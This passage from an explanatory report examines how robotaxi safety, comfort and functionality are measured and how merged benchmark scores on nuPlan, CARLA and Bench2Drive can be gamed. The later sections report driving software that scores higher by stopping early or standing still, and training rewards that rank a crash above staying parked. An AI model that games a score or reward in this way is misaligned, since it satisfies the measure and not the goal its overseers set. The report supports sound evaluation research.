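The second benchmark, two crashes per million miles, is so close to the national crash rate that it may count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. Compared with the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, the robotaxis crash about five times as often. That comparison is still too harsh on Tesla, which has to report some crashes that people would not take to the police. Waymo's unfiltered rate of 7.4 per million miles is a better benchmark. The Poisson interval for Tesla's 14 crashes runs from 10 to 29 per million miles, so Tesla's early fleet very probably crashed more often than Waymo's, even though it had monitors and the reporting rule by then let companies omit more crashes with minor damage.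 The size of the gap is uncertain because the fleets drove in different cities and the mileage is estimated.

Tesla's more recent filings look better. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two incidents between mid-June and mid-July. In each, another driver hit a stationary Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* had warned that the fleet was hardly on the road during an earlier month without crashes. If the fleet drove 50,000 miles in a month, for example, it would have a 42% chance of no crashes even at the old rate of 17.5 crashes per million miles. Without the mileage, a month with few or no crashes could be due to either better software or less driving.

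### Old miles and new software

A fleet's safety record applies to the software that drove the miles, and that software changes. Waymo's page combines data from all its releases because dividing the mileage among them would leave too few crashes in each group. In January 2026 NHTSA estimated that 3,067 Waymo cars used the fifth generation of the company's driving system, and by July Waymo was testing the sixth in a new model of car with a specialist on board.

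Suppose a new release doubles the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles and then drives 10 million miles. The fleet's cumulative rate rises only from 0.67 to 0.69, and the company can still advertise a reduction of 82%. The new release alone has about 13 injury crashes, while the old software would have had between six and seven over the same distance. At the old rate, chance would produce 13 or more about 2% of the time, so a regulator who saw the separate count would have reason to investigate. The same regulator would see nothing unusual in the number of deaths for hundreds of millions of miles.

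An old record is still useful, because the same company tested and approved each release, and a long run of good ones is evidence that its process works. Waymo's police-reportable crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024 while the fleet's mileage more than quadrupled. This supports trust in the next release if that release resembles the previous ones, but much less if the company has replaced the sensors or retrained the whole model.

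Simulation can estimate a release's crash rate before it reaches the road. *TeraSim* (2025) ran the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving stack, through about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times the human rate the paper uses. The simulator gave it perfect information about its surroundings, so the result excludes crashes caused by perception errors. Such figures are more useful for comparing two releases in the same simulator than for predicting how often either will crash on real roads.

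### Near misses

Because crashes are rare, engineers also count near misses. A surrogate safety measure turns a near miss into a number, and the best known is time to collision, which *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines as the time until two road users collide if neither changes course or speed. For a car behind another road user in the same lane it is

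TTC = gap / (v_r − v_f)

where v_r is the speed of the one behind and v_f the speed of the one in front. If a robotaxi doing 10 m/s (36 km/h) is 10 metres behind a cyclist doing 5 m/s, the time to collision is 2 seconds. If it slows to the cyclist's speed, the two are no longer converging and the time becomes infinite. For paths that cross, researchers often use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving the crossing area and the other arriving there.

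Time to collision misses some dangerous driving. If two cars are both travelling at 100 km/h, one 5 metres behind the other, their time to collision is infinite, even though light braking by the front car could cause a crash. The following-distance formula in RSS would flag this gap. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) proposes another measure, which estimates the risk in situations that are not yet conflicts.

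Near misses are useful only if they predict crashes, and the evidence for that is weak. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), road users come through many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds unharmed, and researchers disagree about which values between 1 and 2.5 seconds indicate danger. A count of encounters below 1.5 seconds may therefore reflect local driving habits more than the number of injuries.

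Some researchers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about rare events, to estimate crashes from near misses. They fit a curve to the most severe near misses and extend it to a time to collision of zero. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, 1,000 below 1 second and 100 below half a second. The number falls tenfold with each half second, so extending the pattern predicts 10 crashes. But drivers brake hardest when a crash is closest, so the last half second might reduce the number a hundredfold, leaving one crash. *Simulating the Unseen* makes the general criticism that the method needs strong assumptions about the tail of the distribution, which are hard to check.

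Studies have nevertheless applied the method to data from self-driving cars. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes one that used the cars' own sensors to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Using near misses to specify what an automated car should do has an added difficulty, because a relationship between near misses and crashes among human drivers may not hold for a car that reacts faster than they do and fails for different reasons. The hypothetical fleet that hits every low trailer, for example, would have no near misses with them. Near misses are better as an early warning, since a sudden rise after an update can alert engineers to a possible problem months before the crash rate could.

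### A requirement in terms of a rate

A regulator can turn a crash rate into a requirement by specifying the outcome, the place and the distance. For example, a fleet might have to show with 95% confidence, over its next 20 million miles on Austin's ordinary streets, that it is involved in no more than one injury crash per million miles. A fleet with exactly the permitted rate would average 20 injury crashes over that distance and would have 12 or fewer less than 5% of the time, so 12 is the most a fleet can have and still pass. The regulator also has to define an injury and decide whether a new software release restarts the count.

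Waymo's reported rate in Austin is 0.52, about half the limit, but a fleet with that true rate would fail this test about one time in four. Over 40 million miles, the pass mark would be 29 crashes, and the same fleet would fail about one time in thirty. The longer test is fairer to a good developer, but a dangerous fleet would drive twice as far before failing it. Either version sets the acceptable number of injury crashes on those streets over that distance, without specifying who may be hurt or how the cars should drive.

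## Comfort and functionality as measured quantities

Crash rates don't reflect how often passengers feel sick or arrive late, so developers also measure comfort and functionality. Most comfort metrics cover only the people inside the car. Traffic comfort, which is how easy or hard the car's driving is for other people on the road to deal with, affects more people and is harder to measure.

### Acceleration, jerk and yaw rate

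Passengers hardly feel a steady speed, but they do feel changes in the car's motion. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes. It is longitudinal when it acts along the car, as in braking, and lateral when it acts sideways, as in a bend. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and yaw rate is how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis. Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, calculates acceleration and jerk from the car's actual motion, not from what the software commanded:

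a_lon = (change in speed) / Δt

a_lat = v · ω

j = (change in acceleration) / Δt

Δt is the time between two recordings, v is the speed in metres per second, and ω is the yaw rate in radians per second. A radian is about 57 degrees.

Suppose a robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s² for a red light. If the deceleration builds up over one second, the jerk is 3 m/s³. Over half a second, the jerk is 6 m/s³, and the passengers' heads nod forward. If the robotaxi then takes a corner with a 20-metre radius at 10 m/s, its yaw rate is 0.5 radians per second and its lateral acceleration is 5 m/s². At 8 m/s, these fall to 0.4 radians per second and 3.2 m/s².

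The best-known comfort check comes from nuPlan, a benchmark for planning software. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe its data as 1,300 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. According to the documentation in nuplan-devkit, each simulated run lasts 15 seconds, with ten steps per second. The check covers six quantities, and a planner that exceeds one limit in one of the 150 steps fails the run. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, which documents a later score with a check of the same kind, lists these limits:

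| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ |

The remaining nuPlan limits apply to yaw rate and yaw acceleration. The robotaxi that brakes abruptly exceeds the table's jerk limit, and the one that takes the corner at 10 m/s exceeds the lateral acceleration limit.

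nuPlan's comfort limits are fitted to recordings of expert human drivers. The check therefore tests whether a car moves within the range of those drivers, which is not quite the same as testing whether its passengers are comfortable. Dauner and colleagues report that a replay of the human driving passes 99% of the time. Driving software passes almost as easily on NAVSIM, a related benchmark. *ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 methods, 14 of which scored above 99 out of 100 for comfort, so the measure hardly distinguishes them.

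Other researchers use much stricter or looser limits. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats jerk as comfortable only up to 0.9 m/s³. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) sets the comfortable limit at 1 m/s³ and the acceptable limit at 2 m/s³, and labels anything higher "unsafe". *Open-Source Tool Based Framework for Automated Performance Evaluation of an AD Function* (2024) uses a reference value of 5 m/s³. A car can reach a deceleration of 3 m/s² in 0.6 seconds under the loosest of these limits but needs 3.3 seconds under the strictest. Starting from 36 km/h, it would travel 28 metres in those 3.3 seconds.

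Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because people expect different things from different rides. Rothenhäusler uses separate acceleration and jerk limits for normal and aggressive driving and shows a third set for public transport. All three sets leave out much of what people mean by comfort. *A Nonlinear Constrained Optimization Framework for Comfortable and Customizable Motion Planning* (2013) also lists temperature, air quality, seats and leg room. Passing a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare may also frighten a passenger, even if the car moves smoothly.

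A comfort limit conflicts with safety when somebody steps into the road. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 12 metres once the brakes are fully on, while a car limited to 4.05 m/s² needs about 24 metres. Comfort limits therefore need an exception for emergencies, and a definition of what counts as one. If the definition is too broad, a car can brake hard for shadows and still comply.

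### Motion sickness

A ride without any sudden movements can still make people feel ill. ISO 2631-1, the international standard on how vibration affects people, has a measure for this called the motion sickness dose value:

MSDV = √( ∫ a_w(t)² dt )

The integral covers the whole ride, and a_w is the acceleration, filtered to give most weight to the slow swaying that causes nausea.

Suppose the weighted acceleration has a root mean square of 0.3 m/s² over 20 minutes of stop-and-go traffic. The dose is √(0.09 × 1,200), or 10.4. Another ride is smooth except for one hard stop, with a weighted acceleration of 3 m/s² for two seconds. The dose is √(9 × 2), or 4.2. The stop-and-go ride could pass every nuPlan limit and still be much more likely to make someone sick than the ride with the hard stop.

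The dose also grows with the length of the ride. Ten minutes of the same traffic would give 7.3 instead of 10.4. The standard's main measure of ride comfort is a root mean square, a kind of average, so it would be the same for both rides.

Engineers can calculate the dose for each direction of motion, but *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort* (2025) notes that the standard explains how to interpret it only for vertical motion. A car on a good road moves its passengers mostly forwards, backwards and sideways, and *An eco-driving approach for ride comfort improvement* (2025) reports that later research has shown that sideways acceleration also contributes to sickness. A developer can still use the dose to compare two software releases on the same route, but the standard would give a regulator little help in setting a maximum for robotaxis.

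### Human ratings of driving

Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, examined whether measurements of driving match people's opinion of it. They collected 126 metrics, such as those for speed, steering, braking and lane position, from 281 papers about human drivers. They left out measures of how people feel, including comfort. They also dropped rarely used metrics and, because their simulator had one car on an otherwise empty track, those that involve other vehicles, pedestrians or road signs, leaving 26.

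Sixty-three people with driving licences watched clips of 10 to 15 seconds and rated the driving from 1 to 5. A neural network drove the car, and about half the clips used a deliberately damaged copy of it. The researchers calculated the correlation r between each metric and the average rating, where r runs from −1 to 1 and zero means no linear relationship. Across all three tracks, 13 of the 26 metrics had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. The strongest correlation was with the car's average distance from the centre of the lane (r = −0.64), meaning that people tended to give lower ratings when the car strayed further.

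Some metrics correlated with ratings differently on different roads. Larger steering angles correlated with lower ratings on a gentle lakeside track (r = −0.55) but with higher ratings on a track with narrow bends (r = 0.47). A steering limit based on the lakeside track could therefore penalise good driving on the other. The raters were students and researchers whom Jahangirova and colleagues knew, and they agreed with each other only moderately.

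The researchers also turned the metrics into automatic checks, each of which raises an alarm if any of its metrics passes a threshold. They derived the thresholds from one network and tested them on 33 damaged copies of another, none of which crashed or crossed a line. A check with one metric caught only one of the copies. A check with two, the variation in braking and the largest distance from the lane centre, caught all 33, with false alarms on 7% of the stretches that the undamaged network drove. A check with seven metrics could catch 24 without any false alarms.

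This is good evidence that a few simple metrics can detect worsening software before it crashes, at least on an empty track. It is weaker evidence that they define good driving, because the metric that best matched the ratings would penalize a robotaxi for moving over to give a cyclist more room.

### How standing still became comfortable

Bench2Drive is a widely used benchmark in which driving software completes 220 short routes in a simulator, each built around a difficult situation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains the benchmark's driving score, which starts from the share of the route completed and falls with every infraction. Hitting a pedestrian, for example, halves the score. Bench2Drive reports comfort separately, based on nuPlan's limits.

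Software that drives better on this benchmark appears to be less comfortable. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) compared twenty published methods and found a correlation of −0.73 between comfort and driving score. The method with the highest comfort score, 51.5, had a driving score of only 30.5.

The main cause of low comfort scores on Bench2Drive is a flaw in the metric. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through the benchmark and found that comfort scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still. The low scores are also partly due to the difficulty of the situations, because nuPlan's limits come from ordinary driving, whereas the right response on Bench2Drive is often a hard brake or a sharp swerve.

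Bench2Drive divides each run into one-second segments and calculates the share that are comfortable. A stationary car stays within every comfort limit, so a car stuck behind an obstacle adds a comfortable segment every second. Programming errors increased the advantage of standing still by making almost every segment in which the car moved count as uncomfortable. For example, the code compared yaw rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made every turn look 57 times as fast as it was.

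Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the errors, but the correlation with standing still only fell to 0.66. They then divided each route into 100 stretches of equal length, so that a car had to move to earn comfort, and the correlation fell to 0.06. The change rearranged the ranking, as these four models show:

| Model | Time standing still | Original comfort score (rank of 8) | Corrected comfort score (rank of 8) | Driving score |
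|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46.0 (1st) | 37.2 (5th) | 46.2 |
| SimLingo | 32% | 31.7 (3rd) | 25.9 (8th) | 87.7 |
| PDM-Lite | 20% | 22.8 (5th) | 35.8 (6th) | 96.6 |
| Orion | 23% | 14.8 (7th) | 76.0 (1st) | 75.3 |

With the corrected metric, models that drove faster relative to the traffic around them tended to give a less comfortable ride (r = −0.69). The researchers found no sign that better driving reduces comfort at matched speeds, though eight models are too few to rule out a weak effect.

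A company that counts comfortable seconds on real trips would make the same mistake even without any programming errors. Suppose a robotaxi drives for ten minutes and the ride is uncomfortable for one of them, which gives a comfort score of 90%. If it also waits eleven minutes behind a double-parked van, the score rises to 95%, though few passengers would think the trip had improved.

### Traffic comfort

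That robotaxi's comfort score leaves out the drivers stuck behind it, and its record shows only one passenger arriving eleven minutes late. If 300 cars an hour use the street in its direction and none can get past while it waits, about 55 cars arrive during the eleven minutes and wait an average of five and a half minutes each, for a total delay of about five hours.

A developer could measure traffic comfort by counting how often the driver behind brakes harder than 2 m/s² soon after the robotaxi slows down. It could also use total delay to other vehicles to measure the effect of blocked lanes, and waiting time at junctions to measure hesitation. The car's sensors can record much of this, but they cannot always show the cause. The driver behind may have braked because of the robotaxi, a traffic light or a distraction such as a phone.

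A car that is slightly too cautious can hesitate much longer. Suppose a robotaxi wants to turn across a lane that carries 900 cars an hour, arriving at random. It waits 8 seconds on average if it requires a 6-second gap, and 64 seconds if it requires a 12-second gap. The longer gap makes the turn itself safer, but the wait may tempt drivers behind to overtake or squeeze past.

Some popular tests cannot detect such effects. In one of nuPlan's simulation modes, other road users replay recorded movements, so a driver behind the tested car cannot brake for it. Dauner and colleagues explain that the benchmark therefore counts only collisions that are the tested car's fault. A planner that stops abruptly for no reason may lose points for comfort and progress, but not for the resulting rear-end collision.

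Regulators have tried to put traffic comfort into words. The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems has a requirement on unreasonable disruption to traffic, and the guidance on it proved difficult to write. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the UK proposed a revision in April 2026 that would replace "prevent" with "allow" in a phrase about normal interaction with traffic, and soften "require" to "may technically require" in a phrase about what other drivers have to do.

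The new wording was meant to make clear that a car may join a main road from a slip road, slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though other drivers have to adapt their speed. A strict reader of the earlier wording might have concluded that each of these broke the rule. An automated car that never made other drivers adjust could not merge onto a busy motorway, and stopping at the end of the slip road would disrupt traffic far more.

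The revised wording permits ordinary driving but still leaves "unreasonable" to judgement. Counting the drivers who brake does not show whether a manoeuvre was unreasonable, because the count includes both drivers who make room for a merging car and drivers who react to a pointless stop. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers on the same slip road would be more informative. If drivers behind robotaxis brake hard in 6% of merges and drivers behind humans do so in 2%, the robotaxis are probably merging badly, although the figures do not show what they should do differently.

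Traffic comfort and safety often go together, because a car that surprises the driver behind is more likely to be hit. They conflict when the car has to stop suddenly for a child. Penalising the software every time the driver behind brakes hard would tend to make it brake later or more gently than it should.

### Completed trips and lost time

The simplest measure of functionality is the share of trips a service completes, but that share depends on which trips are counted. Suppose people in a city request 1,000 trips. Of these, 300 start or end outside the area that the company's operational design domain covers. The company declines another 50 because of heavy rain, accepts the remaining 650 and completes 645.

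| Share completed | Result |
|---|---|
| Of accepted trips | 99.2% |
| Of trips inside the operational design domain | 92.1% |
| Of all requests | 64.5% |

A passenger who wants to know whether the car will arrive cares about the 99.2%, and a city that wants to replace a bus route cares about the 64.5%. The middle figure is the easiest to manipulate, because the company can raise it to 99.2% by removing heavy rain from its domain, without completing any more trips. Declining trips in heavy rain may be the safest choice, but a company that had to keep its completion rate high would have a reason to drive anyway.

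Delay has to be measured against a baseline, normally a human driver on the same route. nuPlan scores progress as a share of the distance the human covered, but its human drivers often exceeded the speed limit. If the human drove at 55 km/h where the limit was 50, a planner that kept to the limit would score at most 91%. Dauner and colleagues found that their planner scored 100 for keeping to the speed limit and 90 to 92 for progress, and they consider a perfect progress score practically impossible.

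Bench2Drive instead measures efficiency as the car's speed relative to nearby traffic. A score of 250 means the car averaged two and a half times the speed of the vehicles around it. Some of that may be legitimate if the other vehicles are slow or stopped, but beyond some point a higher score no longer means better service. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* compares two settings of the same trained software, one that chooses a moderate speed and one that chooses the fastest speed it rates as safe. On one model, the faster setting raised efficiency from 176 to 253 and lowered the driving score from 74.3 to 69.5.

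The paper also shows the opposite trade. Adding its planning method to an existing model raised the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 79.9 to 90.3 on a version of NAVSIM that starts cars from slightly altered positions. Progress fell from 89.6 to 78.8, and extended comfort fell from 66.7 to 51.6. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) describes extended comfort as a comparison of the motion in successive plans, so a car whose plans keep changing scores badly. Many passengers would accept a slower and less steady ride for so many fewer collisions, but the three scores do not determine how much slower is acceptable.

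A model may also complete a route with a lot of help from other software. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh et al.) found that Bench2Drive's own controller often replaced the model's chosen steering with steering towards the next point on the route. With this replacement switched off on a set of ten routes, the driving score of one model, UniAD, fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while that of another, VAD, hardly changed. A dummy driver that ignored its sensors, held a steady 18 km/h and steered towards the next point scored 48.6.

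### Disengagements and remote help

When a test car with a safety driver is on real roads, a disengagement occurs when the driver takes over or the software hands back control. California began requiring companies that test there to report disengagements in the mid-2010s, and people soon used miles per disengagement to rank them. Jahangirova and colleagues say that the metrics developers use most, miles driven and the frequency of human intervention, are misleading because they reveal little about the quality of driving.

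Part of the problem is that miles differ. In this invented example, every disengagement happens on a turn across oncoming traffic:

| | Suburban fleet | City-centre fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Disengagements | 10 | 20 |
| Miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Turns across oncoming traffic | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Turns per disengagement | 200 | 2,000 |

The suburban fleet looks ten times better per mile, but the city-centre fleet is ten times better at the manoeuvre that causes the trouble.

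The count also depends on the safety drivers. A company that tells them to take over at the first doubt will test more safely but record more disengagements than a company with identical software that tells them to wait. A public ranking by miles per disengagement therefore gives companies a reason to let their drivers wait longer. A developer can learn more by replaying each takeover in simulation to estimate what the car would have done next. If only one of twenty takeovers prevented a collision and the rest were unnecessary, the developer needs to respond differently than if all twenty prevented collisions.

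A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat can record zero disengagements of this kind however often its software fails to handle a situation, because there is no safety driver to take over. The nearest equivalent is a request for guidance from a person elsewhere. Companies can count requests per trip, or the share of driving time during which a car is receiving help. These figures matter for cost and reliability as well as for judging the software. Suppose each car needs help 2% of the time and one person looks after 20 cars. If requests are independent, two or more cars will need that person at once about 6% of the time. But a power cut that switches off a district's traffic lights could leave most of the cars needing help at once.

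A low rate of requests for help can mean that the software copes well or that it carries on when it should ask. Suppose a robotaxi stops behind the double-parked van and asks a remote operator whether it may cross the solid line. The operator checks the cameras, waits for the cyclist to get clear and approves the manoeuvre 40 seconds later. Most people would call this sensible, and Halder and colleagues recommend that a car get such approval before it deliberately breaks a rule. However, this robotaxi scores worse on trips completed without help than the one that squeezed past the cyclist without asking.

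## What happens when metrics are merged into one score

Developers often have to choose between a safer software release and a faster one. People can weigh that choice themselves when the metrics are separate, but merging them into one score settles it automatically, because the score's formula fixes how much extra speed or comfort makes up for how much extra danger. The formula may allow trade-offs that its writer didn't intend, and software trained to score well tends to end up making them.

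### The nuPlan score

The nuPlan benchmark, whose comfort limits many researchers use, scores each simulated run from 0 to 100. As *CaRL* (2025) explains, the score multiplies a set of gates by a weighted mean:

score = 100 × gates × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C) / 16

To pass the four gates, the car must not cause a collision, leave the drivable surface, drive the wrong way or get stuck. Failing a gate usually makes the whole score zero, though hitting a static object only halves it. In the weighted mean, T is 1 if the time to collision stays within its limit and 0 otherwise. P is progress, S is compliance with the speed limit, and C is 1 if the car stays within every comfort limit.

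| What goes wrong in an otherwise perfect run | Score |
|---|---|
| The car exceeds a comfort limit | 87.5 |
| The car makes only 60% of the expected progress | 87.5 |
| The time to collision falls below its limit | 68.75 |
| The car causes a collision with another road user | 0 |

Losing all comfort therefore lowers the score as much as losing 40% of progress, since comfort's weight of 2 is 40% of progress's weight of 5. Many passengers would accept a jolt to avoid falling that far behind, but tuning a planner to this score does not favor the jolt.

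Whether a measure is a gate or a term in the mean matters even more than its weight. If driving direction were a fifth term with a weight of 5, the weights would add up to 21, and a car that drove the wrong way down a street but did everything else perfectly would score 16/21, or 76 out of 100. The trade-off between comfort and progress would stay the same, because losing all of the comfort score or 40% of the progress score would leave 19/21.

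The gates protect safety only within a single run, because the benchmark averages the scores of all runs. Over 100 runs, a planner that crashes once and is otherwise perfect scores 99, which ranks it above a planner that never crashes but gives nine uncomfortable rides and scores 98.9.

Developers tune their software to this score. *CaRL* describes a learned planner whose developers adjusted its training reward to reflect the score's weights and doubled the training to a billion samples. The planner scored 93.87 when other traffic replayed recorded movements and 93.12 when traffic reacted to it. PDM-Closed, a leading rule-based planner, scores about 92.8 and 92.1, and this was the first purely learned planner to beat it in both kinds of traffic. A gain of one point could mean one fewer crash or eight fewer uncomfortable rides in 100 runs, and the total does not show which.

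### When stopping early pays

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard that ranks driving software on long, difficult routes. The driving score on version 2.0 of the leaderboard is

score = R × p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …

where R is the percentage of the route the car completes, and each p is a penalty factor for one type of infraction, which the car commits n times. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes the route and hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6², or 36.

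Because the factors multiply, each crash removes a share of the remaining score. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40 points and the tenth lowers it by 0.4. However, a car that keeps driving always risks losing points it has already earned.

To see when stopping pays, suppose that infractions multiply the score by a factor I for every kilometre driven. A car that stops after a fraction x of a route of L kilometres has driven Lx kilometres, so its expected score is roughly

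S(x) = 100 · x · I^(Lx)

The slope of this curve is

dS/dx = 100 · I^(Lx) · (1 + L · x · ln I)

Since I is less than 1, ln I is negative. The slope is positive at first and reaches zero at

x = −1 / (L · ln I)

If this x is less than 1, the score peaks before the end of the route. For I = 0.8 and L = 10, the peak is at x = 0.45:

| Car stops after | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 km | 12.8 |
| 4.5 km | 16.5 |
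| 7 km | 14.7 |
| 10 km (finish) | 10.7 |

The best distance to drive before stopping, Lx, is −1 / ln I, or about 4.5 km in this example. It doesn't depend on the length of the route, so the car should stop after about 4.5 km even on a 50-kilometre route.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, found this flaw while preparing an entry for the leaderboard. For a route length of 10.295 km, they calculated that stopping early pays whenever I is below 0.907. They estimated a factor of only 0.43 for their own driving model, TransFuser++, which put the best stopping point at 11.5% of the route, or about 1.2 km. They programmed the car to stop after 1.5 km and tested it on CARLA's 20 validation routes:

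| | Tries to finish | Stops after 1.5 km |
|---|---|---|
| Share of route completed | 68.5% | 11.5% |
| Driving score | 0.96 | 5.10 |

The score rose fivefold although the car drove only a sixth as far. For a stop at 1.5 km, the formula predicts about 4 points, close to the actual score. It predicts only 0.02 for finishing the route, partly because it assumes the same infraction rate everywhere. CARLA scores each route separately and then averages the results, so a few good routes can keep the mean well above 0.02.

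On the official test routes, the team's entry came second with a score of 5.6, after completing 11.8% of the distance. The winner scored 6.9 and completed 18.1%. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all the good entries stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. The low completion rates are consistent with this, but the cars could also have got stuck.

### The corrected score

CARLA has since acknowledged that participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their software. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the product of penalty factors with

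P = 1 / (1 + Σ c·n)

where n is again the number of infractions of one type and c is a coefficient for their severity. According to Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, c is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.6 for a fixed object. If infractions add k to the sum for every kilometre driven, the score becomes

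S(x) = 100 · x / (1 + k · L · x)

which rises all the way to x = 1, so finishing always pays.

Finishing a route may score only slightly higher than stopping early. A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route scores 11.1 if it stops halfway and 12.5 if it finishes. This result depends on a constant infraction rate. If the second half is harder and the car hits two vehicles per kilometre there, finishing scores only 8.7, which is less than the score for stopping halfway.

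Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different correction that bases the penalty on infractions per kilometre instead of their total number. With the old penalty factors, the car in this example would score 30 at the halfway point and 46 at the end, so finishing the route would still raise its score. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) use this normalised score for long routes because they find the original score inconsistent on them.

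A corrected formula still has to merge different kinds of failure. Koran and colleagues added a collision-warning signal to TransFuser++ in two ways, by briefly retraining the existing model and by training a new one from scratch. They used the new formula without early stopping and averaged three evaluations:

| | Existing model, retrained | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per km | 1.609 | 1.583 |
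| Share of route completed | 41.9% | 46.4% |
| Driving score | 5.07 | 4.88 |

The new model drove further and had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre, but it scored lower because it committed more infractions of other kinds. A developer who cares mainly about collisions might still choose the new model.

### Comparing a crash with staying parked

In their 2021 review of 19 papers, Knox and colleagues also tested whether the rewards made sense. They examined ten papers in detail, and nine of these gave enough information for the calculations.

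The preference test compares two cases that almost everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Staying parked should earn the higher total reward, but in seven of the nine papers the drive that ended in a crash earned more.

A merged score can rate a trip that ends in a crash above staying parked. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 40 for a crash. If it crashes after 5 kilometres, it scores 10 points, while a parked car scores 0. If it loses 200 points for a crash instead, the same trip scores −150, which is below the score for staying parked.

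Knox and colleagues' second test, the indifference test, measures how much risk a reward accepts. It finds the probability p of arriving safely at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p · G(arrives) + (1 − p) · G(crashes)

G is the total reward for a trip. With the 200-point penalty, the equation is 0 = 100p − 150(1 − p), so p, the chance of arriving, is 0.6. On average, a car with that chance completes three trips for every two that end in a crash halfway, and drives 20 kilometres per crash. Any car that crashes less often gets a higher total reward on average by driving than by staying parked.

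None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

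These penalties are low because a car that still drives badly may learn not to move at all if the penalty for a crash is too high. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably good driver, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the software improves. The true value can be very large. The human drivers in the insurance institute's study had a police-reported crash about once every 400,000 kilometres. If a reward gives 10 points per kilometre, the crash penalty would have to be 4 million points for driving at that crash rate to score no better than staying parked.

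The test does not measure how safely a trained car will drive. Software trained on a lenient reward may still learn to avoid crashes if doing so takes little time. But whenever safety and progress conflict, the reward trades one against the other at the same rate. With 10 points per kilometre and a 200-point crash penalty, one extra kilometre offsets a 5% chance of a crash.

The two benchmark scores also fail the preference test, because neither can rank staying parked above a crash. Both give zero to a car that goes nowhere, and neither can fall below zero. On CARLA, a parked car scores zero, while one that hits another vehicle halfway along its route scores 30 under the old formula and 29 under the new one. On nuPlan, both cars score zero. This does little harm in a contest where every program has to drive, but it matters much more if a developer uses such a score as a training reward.

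A ranked list of rules with collisions at the top passes the preference test but fails the second in the opposite way. If any increase in crash risk outweighs everything lower on the list, the car should stay parked unless driving is perfectly safe. A developer could fix this by treating all risks below a chosen level, such as one crash per million kilometres, as equal. The car could then make progress when its risk was below that level and would otherwise stay parked. This design passes both tests, but someone has to choose the level.

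Knox and colleagues also propose money as a common unit. If a passenger values a trip at $2 per kilometre and an average crash costs $50,000, the reward passes the preference test, and the value of travel equals the cost of crashes at one crash per 25,000 kilometres. That is still 16 times the human crash rate, so even a reward based on plausible costs can permit driving that the public would reject.

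### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. CARLA's driving score was a reasonable guide to driving quality while only better driving could raise it. Once a team worked out where to stop the car, the score rose even though the car covered less of the route.

This has happened several times on the leaderboard. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, its first version did not penalise slow driving, so cars drove slowly enough that pedestrians hardly mattered. Software could also ignore stop signs. The first version of their own planner, PlanT, ignored both pedestrians and stop signs and still matched the expert program it had learned from.

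CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* therefore introduced a penalty for driving too slowly compared with nearby traffic, which applies each time the car completes a quarter of the route. A car that stops after 1.5 kilometres of a 12-kilometre route never completes a quarter, so it avoids this penalty too.

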